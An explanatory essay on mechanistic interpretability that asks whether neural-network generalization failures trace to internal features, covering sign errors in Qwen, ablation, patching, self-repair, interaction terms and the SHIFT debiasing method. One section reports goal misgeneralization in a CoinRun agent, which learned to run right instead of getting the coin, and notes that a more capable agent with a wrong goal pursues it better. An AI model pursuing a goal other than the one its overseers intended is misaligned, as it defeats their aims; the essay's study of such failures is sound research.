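# Can every generalization failure of a neural network be traced to particular internal features?

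## Features, circuits and failures on unfamiliar inputs

A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network does well on a large set of examples. A network that does very well on those examples can still fail on new kinds of input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what networks do, including how they fail, by studying their internal parts. Their explanations usually identify some internal features, which are properties the network represents, and describe how these features connect. Researchers don't yet know whether every failure on new inputs has an explanation of this kind.

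Qwen-2.5-72B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was asked for the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, a single number calculated from the sixteen entries by a long chain of multiplications and additions. It answered 323 instead of 83. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) checked the model's written working and found that every product and sum was correct, but at one position the model had written a minus where the method requires a plus, and it carried the wrong sign through the rest of the calculation. They also found that two late layers, 75 and 78, push towards a minus even in solutions where the model correctly writes a plus. Layer 77 pushes towards a plus, most strongly when the model ends up writing one. The error occurs when nothing counters the push towards a minus.

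On one reading, layers 75 and 78 are defective because they write signs without regard to the problem, even if their output is often right. On another, defaulting to minus and correcting when a plus is due is a workable way to write signs, and the mistake lies in how the default and the correction balanced on this matrix. The measurements fit both readings, but an engineer would look for different things under each, because on the second reading each layer could appear sound when inspected by itself.

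### How a transformer passes information along

Qwen, like most current language models, is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the modestly sized model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

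Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Attention heads and feed-forward neurons both add to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the last word of a sentence can bring in information from the first. Each layer has several heads, which run in parallel and whose outputs are summed. Feed-forward neurons, often called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) neurons, work within one position. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple non-linear function and adds the result back.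 After the last layer, unembedding converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model is more likely to output tokens with higher scores.

Since everything adds, the final score comes apart into a sum as well. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the lead of "minus" over "plus" in the determinant example is

lead = u·x₀ + Σ u·hᵢ + Σ u·mⱼ

where x₀ is the original token vector, the hᵢ are the outputs of the attention heads, the mⱼ are the outputs of the feed-forward layers, and u is the direction in the stream along which the two scores differ. Each term gives one part's direct contribution. Agarwal and colleagues found Qwen's opposing layers by reading off terms of this sort. The sum has a blind spot, however: a head may contribute nothing directly and still have supplied the information on which a later layer acts.

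### Components, features and circuits

Heads, neurons and layers are components, the physical parts of the network. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, such as "this text is French" or "the state in question is Texas". Neurons and features do not always match one to one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, rather than to something that cats and cars share. Another neuron in the same network detects cars from windows above wheels, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

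Olah and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together. When both are present, their features interfere. This is a reason to worry about new inputs, which may combine features that rarely occurred together in training. So a feature is usually a direction in the network's activations (the numbers it computes for a given input, unlike its fixed weights), and one component may carry many features.

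To recover the directions, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N d_N

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the dictionary's fixed directions, and the f's measure how strongly each direction is present. Nearly all the f's are zero for any given input. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) used an SAE with 32,768 features, 50 of them active at a time, on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. People or other models label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. An SAE only approximates the network it describes, and the approximation may get worse on unfamiliar inputs.

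In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied a relative of the SAE with 30 million features to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They say that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy", and they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. That seems right, because a "Texas" feature has to be inferred and the inference can be wrong, whereas a network's layers are specified in its design.

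A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that together carry out a task. InceptionV1 uses a circuit to detect curves. At each point along a curve, earlier detectors tuned to a similar orientation excite the later detector, and those tuned to the opposite orientation inhibit it.

### What counts as a generalization failure

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that differs systematically from the training inputs. A new photograph of a dog is not OOD if the training set had many dog photographs. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) adopts one of several formal definitions, based on meaning. Its test images show rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, and views through a microscope, neither of which has a category in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The networks assigned these images to many unrelated labels. Inputs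 can also be unfamiliar in length or format, or because they combine familiar parts in a new way. Handling new combinations correctly is called compositional generalization.

A generalization failure is wrong or unwanted behaviour on new inputs by a network that behaved well on its training inputs. The line between new inputs and training inputs is less clear for language models, because their training text covers so much. Qwen's determinant is a borderline case because it is a new problem of an ordinary type.

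"Wrong or unwanted" covers both failures of ability, such as Qwen's error, and failures of conduct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure of conduct in an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent dodged as competently as before but generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. The researchers had meant it to learn to get the coin, but it had learned to go right. They call this goal misgeneralization, as opposed to a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

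The distinction matters for repair. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with an internal model of how its surroundings change. Improving that model should make the agent more competent, but an agent with the wrong goal will then pursue that goal more effectively. The distinction also matters for diagnosis. After a wrong answer, one can search for the step that first produced a wrong value, but the CoinRun agent may contain no such step, since it could represent the positions of walls and enemies accurately.

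### Four tools and one example

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues traced a circuit that produces this answer. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group they labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features together promote "say Austin". The model also uses a shortcut that skips the intermediate step.

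A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from activations. To probe for the state a city is in, one would record activations on many prompts that name cities and train the classifier to separate Texan cities from Californian ones. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, suggest that this weakness helped to drive the field towards experiments that intervene on a network's internals. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a probe on the raw activations of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, distinguished failed runs from successful ones with a score of 0.929, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The hundred most useful SAE features did almost as well, at 0.927, but the causal explanation that the leading feature first suggested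 did not hold up.

Ablation means switching a feature or component off, or fixing it at its average, to see what changes. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger version that pushed features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, the model completed the sentence with a word that was not a capital.

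Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the network into another, to see which behaviour follows it. The natural partner for the Dallas prompt is the same sentence with Oakland, which leads through California to Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues carried out a close variant: on the Dallas prompt they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features that they had identified in the Oakland run. The model answered "Sacramento". Mueller and colleagues express the logic of such experiments as a difference,

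effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where x is the prompt, m is some measure of the output (the score of "Austin", say), z₁ is the natural value of the internal part z, and z₂ is the value that the experimenter forces on it. In ablation z₂ is zero or an average, and in patching it comes from another run.

Steering strengthens or weakens a feature or component while the network runs, by an amount the experimenter chooses. One could strengthen "California" gradually until the answer changes, and the amount required would be informative. Lindsey and colleagues needed stronger steering in the swaps that replaced Texas with something other than a US state. They suggest that the features for these substitutes fit less naturally into the circuit.

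No single tool is enough to show that a part caused a failure. A small set of parts counts as a local cause only if it passes four tests, which draw on several kinds of evidence.

### Where the fault could lie

The most familiar possibility is that a feature responds to the wrong thing. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention image networks that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. This works on anglers' photographs but fails on a fish in the sea. Mueller and colleagues raise the same worry about refusals, since a model may refuse a request because it is toxic or merely because it mentions a particular demographic group. If all failures were like this, the prospects for repair would be good. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes using interventions to identify the activations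 that matter on out-of-distribution inputs, and then making the network rely on those alone.

The features may instead be right but have the wrong weights, as with Qwen's signs. Sandoval describes another possible case in Llama-3.1-8B, which correctly says that 9.8 is bigger than 9.11 when the prompt is a plain statement but gets it wrong in a question-and-answer layout. He reports that the two runs share 80% of their SAE features at layer 10, but that features registering the layout are at least 1.5 times as strong in the failing run. The study needs caution because it is inconsistent about the repair, saying in one place that it requires all 32 of the layer's attention heads and in another that any eight even-numbered heads are enough. The repair also worked on only one of the two number pairs that showed the error. The case is still a useful illustration, and it raises the problem of which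 part to blame when the weights are wrong. If Qwen's layer 77 pushes too weakly, one could call that layer faulty, but it is too weak only relative to layers 75 and 78, so one could equally say that they push too strongly.

A model can also represent a feature correctly but fail to use it. The feature may lie along a direction to which later layers are insensitive, or it may become active too late. A transformer runs through its layers once, in a fixed order. If "Texas" became active only after the layers that supply state capitals, the model could fail to answer "Austin" even though a probe would detect the correct state.

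Some quantities depend on the whole input and can change even when each part stays the same. For example, an attention head gives each token a score s, and token i receives a share e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ) of its attention, summing over all tokens in view. Suppose one token matters and scores 5, while the rest score 0. With 100 other tokens, its share is about 60%. With 10,000, it is about 1.5%. The head's weights have not changed and it still scores the right token highest, but that token now contributes very little to its output. Real heads may compensate by widening the gaps between scores, so this calculation is not a finding about any particular model, but it shows how length alone could cause a failure.

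Finally, a failure may not be traceable to a small part of the network. Agarwal and colleagues tried to correct sign errors by subtracting a single direction from the residual stream. In Llama-3.3-70B, this flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs on calculus problems. In Microsoft's Phi-4 it flipped almost none, although the sign emerged at the same late depth. About fifteen of Phi-4's layers contribute to the sign redundantly, so no single layer is responsible, and the sign's median lead over the alternative is 17.8 logits, or odds of about fifty million to one. But because these layers all push toward the same sign, they may together express only one feature, so a failure spread across many components might still have a short description.

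### Where the idea came from

The current proposal that features and circuits are the proper units of explanation comes from Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, who made three claims in 2020 that they called speculative: features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions; weights connect features into circuits; and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They modelled these on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, and noted that his third was badly wrong. Their evidence came from InceptionV1. They gave seven arguments for curve detectors, including that weights they set by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, largely reproduced the detectors' behaviour. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim. They also thought it likely that, with enough effort, statements about a model's behaviour could be broken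 down into statements about circuits. If this is true of behaviour in general, it also applies to failures.

Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to transformers a year later, starting with toy models of at most two layers and no feed-forward neurons. Successes in larger models followed, though *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of them concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs. They also tend to concern correct answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines the much-studied task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Previously identified circuits for this task in GPT-2 small agreed with the full model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of its errors. Restoring some omitted attention heads to one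 circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, with hardly any loss on correct answers. Most of those errors therefore depended on identifiable heads that the original circuit had left out, but a quarter remained unexplained.

Two of the largest teams in the field have since given up complete decomposition as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced the change at Google DeepMind, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) did so for Anthropic, citing the needs of present-day safety work. Work on tracing particular failures continues, and Lindsey lists finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour among his team's current tasks.

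## What it takes to trace a failure to a part of the network

In one sense, every failure of a transformer can be traced to its parts, because each token's score is a sum of direct contributions from the components. The earlier formula for Qwen's signs left out normalization, in which the model divides the stream by a quantity σ before unembedding. σ measures the overall size of the stream after the last layer and depends on every component at once, so the breakdown is not strictly additive. In *The Hydra Effect*, a study of a 7-billion-weight language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) therefore hold σ fixed at its value on a particular run. Each component then contributes a definite number to each score, and these numbers add up exactly.

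Such a breakdown exists for right answers as well as wrong ones, so it does not by itself show which part of the network caused a failure. Suppose the right answer loses to a wrong one by a single logit in a model with 32 layers. Each layer adds two terms to the difference between their scores, one from its attention heads and one from its feed-forward neurons. Raising any one of these 64 terms by slightly more than 1 would have made the right answer win, so the arithmetic is no reason to blame one over another. A negative term is not necessarily a fault either. McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers often lower the score of the token the model ranks highest, even on factual prompts that the model completes correctly.

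### Four tests

A claim that certain parts caused a failure is informative only if it could have turned out false. To count as a local cause, a set of parts has to pass four tests:

1. Size: the set contains few parts.
2. Selectivity: changing those parts removes the failure and little else.
3. Route: the failure really runs through those parts. It is not enough that a change there repairs it.
4. Prediction: the account predicts further failures, on inputs that nobody used in arriving at it.

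The size test has no sharp threshold, but the researcher must fix in advance what counts as a part. Otherwise one could define a single "part" as whatever distinguishes the failing runs from the others, and every failure would pass the test. This is a real risk, because Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible mapping can align any network with any algorithm (cited in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026). The selectivity test excludes crude repairs, such as forcing Qwen to write a plus everywhere, which would correct its wrong minus signs but also replace the right ones.

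Using prediction as a test has a well-known precedent. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The practical-goals criterion is more lenient than the test here, because a repair that happens to work would satisfy it. Sandoval's repair for 9.8 and 9.11 does poorly on the test here because it failed on the other number pair with the same error.

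*From Approximation to Emergence* requires four kinds of evidence before accepting a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on held-out examples. These tests suit behaviour one wants to keep. For a failure, the expected effects reverse, so ablating the responsible parts should remove the failure, and copying their state into a run without the failure should cause it.

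### When parts interact

The usual way to trace a failure to a part of the network is to remove that part and measure how much the output falls. This can give misleading results even with two parts. Let v(S) be the output when only the parts in S are present, and suppose the network outputs 1 if features A and B are both active, and 0 otherwise. Removing A lowers the output by v(AB) − v(B) = 1 − 0 = 1. Removing B also lowers it by 1. The separate effects sum to 2, twice the actual output. If instead either feature is enough to produce an output of 1, removing just one of them lowers the output by 1 − 1 = 0. Both features then appear irrelevant, although removing them together lowers the output to 0.

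The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint product among its contributors, avoids the double counting. It adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each part with its average contribution. With two parts there are two orders, so

Shapley value of A = ½ · [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ · [v(AB) − v(B)]

For AND this is ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½, and for OR it is ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½. The shares always add up to the total, but they are the same for two opposite mechanisms. They are also the same if A and B simply contribute half of the output each, an arrangement that *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls an ADDER gate. What separates the three is the interaction term,

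interaction = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

which measures how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate ones.

| | A AND B | A OR B | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with A alone, or B alone | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of removing one part | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Sum of the two separate costs | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each part | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | 0 |

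If a network gives a wrong answer only when two parts both contribute to it (AND), repairing either part fixes the answer, so two research teams could each report a different part as the cause. If either part is enough to produce the wrong answer (OR), a team that repairs one part at a time will find no cause.

The direction of the experiment matters too. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares noising, which copies states from a corrupted run into a clean one, with denoising, which copies clean states into a corrupted run. Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate but misses both inputs of an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. Most methods for discovering circuits rely on noising, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* concludes that they can't fully recover OR gates. People who repair failures usually use denoising, because they start from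 a run that went wrong, so they can miss the inputs of an AND gate. If a correct answer needs both A and B, and an unfamiliar input has disturbed both, restoring only one won't correct the answer, and the failure can seem to come from neither.

With more parts there are more interactions, since three parts can depend on each other in ways that don't show up in any pair. These interactions can have large effects. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied the Mary-and-John name task in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit for this task lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by 4.75 logits, but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the lead by 1.44 logits when the circuit was intact and raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already gone. So whether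 those 118 heads help or harm the model on this task depends on whether the circuit is intact.

### Self-repair

Trained networks contain a good deal of OR-like redundancy, and it often becomes visible only when someone damages them. Self-repair is the tendency of later components to compensate when a researcher ablates an earlier one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

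self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the ablated head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues had expected ablating a layer to lower the top token's score by at least the layer's direct contribution, since ablation might also disrupt later components. In most layers, the score fell by less. When they ablated attention layer 18 of the Chinchilla model on one prompt, layer 20 increased its own contribution, and late feed-forward layers reduced the top token's score by less than before. Together, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost score at middle layers. They named this compensation the Hydra effect.

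If a researcher ablates an attention head that pushes a model towards a wrong answer, later components can make up most of the push, and the model may still give the wrong answer. This result does not show that the head had nothing to do with the error.

Backup heads in GPT-2 small can hide a cause almost completely. Three other heads, known as name movers, copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the name's lead of 2.57 logits by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in all the usual measurements of single components on the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice,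 once with the name movers in place and once without them, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. This identified the known backups with a score of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that examines only the intact model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the researcher must already know which heads to remove first, and someone investigating an unexplained failure may not. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads, matched for the damage they cause, the score fell to about 0.40.

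Researchers disagree about what self-repair is. Rushing and Nanda found it across several families of models but judged it too noisy to have a single explanation, since it varied greatly between tokens and sometimes overcorrected. They attributed possibly 30% of it to normalization, which involves no backup component. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so σ falls, and dividing by a smaller σ amplifies everything that remains.

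Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that most of the compensation is there before the ablation. They had four models judge statements true or false, and in each they found one or two neurons that account for a little over half of the verdict. They then varied that signal by degrees, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through none (λ = 0) to full reversal (λ = −1), and measured the contribution E of other neurons and directions further on. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise. They mostly found straight lines,

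E(λ) = own + γλ

with a fixed slope γ for each direction. Lines that they fitted to three doses predicted two further doses to within a median of 9% of each direction's range. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 counterweights, because they oppose the main signal all the time, and removing the signal only releases them. The evidence comes mainly from one kind of task, and they selected directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. Seven of the ten heads they could test on GPT-2's name task also behaved as counterweights.

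This would make failures easier to trace, because a counterweight is active in the original failing run, where researchers can look for it. It would also mean that a component can oppose the right answer on every input as part of its ordinary function. If that opposition outweighs the support for the right answer on an unfamiliar input, the network can fail even though every component behaves as usual.

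Self-repair also complicates what "cause" means. Mueller and colleagues start from the philosopher David Lewis's definition, on which an effect depends on a cause if it would not have occurred without it. By that definition, GPT-2's answer hardly depends on the name movers, although they produce it. Philosophers call such cases preemption. For example, an assassin who shoots first is the killer even if a second was waiting to fire. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that acts in the intact network or with the circuits that would replace it, and leave the question open. For a failure that has already happened, responsibility seems to lie with the components that acted on that run, as it does with the first assassin, and the route test concerns those components. The backups matter for selectivity, because a repair that ignores them will not last.

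### Repair without the cause

Ablation can miss the cause of a failure. Patching can also mislead, because a patch may correct a failure that the patched component didn't cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. It is especially easy to confuse a remedy with a cause in a transformer, because all components write to the same residual stream. If a late layer writes too little of some direction, patching an attention head elsewhere can make up the difference.

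*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a patch may restore the measured behaviour by accident, without restoring the variable the researcher had in mind. The patched state may also be incompatible with the rest of the network's activations and put the network in a state that no input produces. A subtler problem can arise when the patch covers only one direction within a component. That direction may combine a part that varies between inputs but that later layers ignore with a part that later layers would use but that hardly varies on real inputs. Patching the direction changes the second part, which alters the output through a pathway that was inactive in the original run. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* credits Makelov and colleagues with demonstrating this, and notes that Wu and colleagues disputed how common it is in practice. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), transplanting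 internal states often improved accuracy when separately learned skills failed together, but given such problems, the paper does not treat those gains as evidence of the pathway by which the skills had failed.

To get better evidence about the route, a researcher can first check, before intervening, whether the suspected part is in a different state on the failing run than on closely matched successful runs. Copying the failing state into a successful run should produce the same wrong answer, and copying unrelated states of similar size should not. The researcher can also block the supposed route and see whether the effect stops. Gong and colleagues used this blocking test to study self-repair. After removing the name movers, they froze the suspected backups at the outputs they had given in the intact model, and the right name's lead fell sharply. This shows that the compensation had been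 running through those heads, which their ranking alone could not establish.

### Separating a part's own effect from its interactions

Epidemiologists have long dealt with causes that work partly through an intermediate step and partly in combination with it. Mediation analysis divides an effect between such routes. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, explain a version that keeps interaction separate, which VanderWeele had published the year before. Let A be an exposure, M an intermediate step and Y an outcome, each either 0 or 1. Write Y₁₀ for the outcome with the exposure and without the intermediate step, and M₁ and M₀ for the intermediate step with and without the exposure. With I = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀, the total effect is

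(Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + I · M₀ + I · (M₁ − M₀) + (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) · (M₁ − M₀)

The four terms are the direct effect, the interaction that would occur even if the exposure did not change M, the interaction that occurs because the exposure changes M, and the pure indirect effect. I is the same interaction term as for the AND and OR gates. Ikram and VanderWeele give clownfish as one example. All clownfish are born male, and in a group of males (A) one becomes female (M). Offspring (Y) require both a male and a female, so the whole effect of A on Y is interaction through M.

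To apply this to a failure, let A be the change from a familiar input to an unfamiliar one, M the state of a component, and Y the strength of the failure. If M = 0 stands for the component's state on the familiar input and M = 1 for its state on the unfamiliar one, then M₀ = 0 and M₁ = 1, and the formula shortens to

total = (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) + I

A large first term means the failure occurs even with the component held in its familiar state, so the cause lies elsewhere. A large second term means the component's new state is enough to cause the failure in an otherwise familiar run, which is strong evidence for a local cause. If the term I dominates, the new state does harm only when combined with other changes caused by the input.

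Ordinary patching does not separate these. Restoring a component's familiar state in a failing run measures Y₁₁ − Y₁₀, which equals the second term plus I. The repair can therefore succeed completely even if the component's new state would do no harm on a familiar input. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that noising experiments in transformers always measure this mixture. On the name task in GPT-2 small, head 9 of layer 9 has the largest effect of its own, adding 2.575 logits to the right name's lead, but its interaction with the rest of the model is −2.281. Patching measures the sum, 0.294, which moves the head from first to twelfth in the ranking.

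They also derive the size of the interaction, which is the product of three things: how far the change of input moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the output curves between the two states. When two prompts differed by a single word, such as a singular changed to a plural, rankings with and without the interaction correlated at 0.996. On a task about completing ranges of years, where the prompts differed more, the correlation fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. This makes generalization failures harder to study, since an unfamiliar input is likely to differ greatly from any familiar input it could be paired with. Choosing the closest successful input available should reduce the problem.

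Interaction is not always large, even between heads that belong to one circuit. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested whether a name mover's effect stays the same after a change to one of the heads that normally guide its attention. They forced each head's output to chosen values and computed

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

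where u and v are replacement outputs for the guiding head and the name mover, and 0 means the normal output. This has the same form as I. In a typical run T was only 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect, though the largest value within a run was typically 17.4%. The finding is compatible with the large interaction in head 9 of layer 9, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured that head against everything else in the model, whereas Kadu and colleagues measured heads only two at a time, in twelve pairs. By forcing the name mover's output, they also excluded the main way in which the guiding heads are thought to influence it, namely by changing what it attends to.

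Patching one head at a time could not have settled the question, because it never produces two of the four combinations in the formula. The untested share grows with the number of components. Kadu and colleagues considered an idealized case in which each component responds linearly to earlier ones and the candidate explanations are polynomials of degree three. In that case, patching single components leaves 30% of the dimensions of the space of explanations untested when there are two components, and 71.4% when there are five.

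A strong interaction doesn't rule out a local cause. If two features produce a failure only together, the pair can still pass all four tests: it is small, changing either feature may be selective, the failure runs through both, and one can predict that the failure will recur wherever both are active. But the pair is harder to find than a single feature would be. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 triples, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues expect that treating all interactions exactly is infeasible for current models. A researcher who tests every head singly and finds no cause is therefore far from ruling out that a small set of heads is responsible.

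## Features that respond to the wrong thing

Searching a network head by head takes a lot of work, partly because nobody knows in advance what each head does. When the parts are features with recognizable meanings, a person can sometimes find the cause of a failure by reading through a list of them. In the clearest cases, a feature correlated with the right answer throughout training but no longer did afterwards.

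### A profession classifier that learned gender

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, produced such a failure on purpose. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that when gender and profession predicted different answers, the classifier's answer matched gender about three times out of four.

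Their repair, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), needs no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. It starts from sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs and the residual stream of every layer. These leave 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The researchers then ranked the features by how much ablating each one would lower the log probability the classifier assigns to the right label on the biased training data. Ablating every feature separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects from the slope of the log probability with respect to each feature's value, averaged over ten points between the actual value and zero. Sixty-seven features passed their threshold.

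For each of the 67 features, a person then looked at the texts that activate it most and the words whose probability it changes most. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. Some of these promote female-associated language in biographies of women. The researchers set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still at zero.

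| Classifier on Pythia-70M | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ablating 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
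| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A gender score of 50% is chance. Concept bottleneck probing is a rival method in which the classifier's only inputs are how closely a text matches each concept on a chosen list. The methods in the two rows that use balanced data have an unfair advantage, because that data lets them select the 55 neurons or features that contribute most to predicting gender. Even so, selecting neurons works much worse than SHIFT, because the neurons that carry information about gender also carry information about profession. The person's choice of features did as well as the automatic choice on profession, and better on the worst group.

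This comes close to passing all four tests for a local cause. Fifty-five features is more than a handful, but each dictionary holds 32,768, and one word describes what most of the 55 have in common. Ablating them removed the classifier's dependence on gender and made it better at its task, while ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing. The person also picked the features before anyone tested the repair on male nurses and female professors, so that test checked a real prediction.

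SHIFT worked less well when the team repeated the experiment on a larger model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. Ablating 43 of 46 features lowered the gender score from 81.9% to 51.5% but raised profession accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%, while concept bottleneck probing reached 90.2%. Retraining after SHIFT raised accuracy to 95.0%, as high as training on balanced data, so the damage from ablation was easy to undo. How selective such a repair can be also depends on the sparse autoencoder that supplies the features. *Aligned Training* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders on a benchmark adapted from SHIFT. On Pythia-160M, its training method allowed cleaner removal than the standard one at every level of sparsity.

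SHIFT was easy to apply in the gender case in one respect, because a feature for "she" and "her" looks nothing like a feature for nursing. If someone trained a classifier to recognize true statements, using only statements that educated people judge reliably, it might come to rely on a feature for "educated people believe this" instead of the intended feature, "this is true". Both would be active on the same training statements, and a person reading their top examples might be unable to tell them apart. The cause of the failure could be just as small as in the gender case and still be very hard to identify.

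### When a rule that uses few features carries over

One might think that the classifier failed because it drew on too much of the input, and that a simpler rule would have been safer. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a theorem that makes this precise. Suppose each input has n features, and call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of them. The number of training examples required is

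m ≥ C · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

where C is a constant and d measures the flexibility of the permitted rules (their VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules on k given features can label in every possible way). With probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted k-sparse rule that fits all the training examples will then be wrong on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs. The term k log n is the price of not knowing which features matter. It is a low price, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

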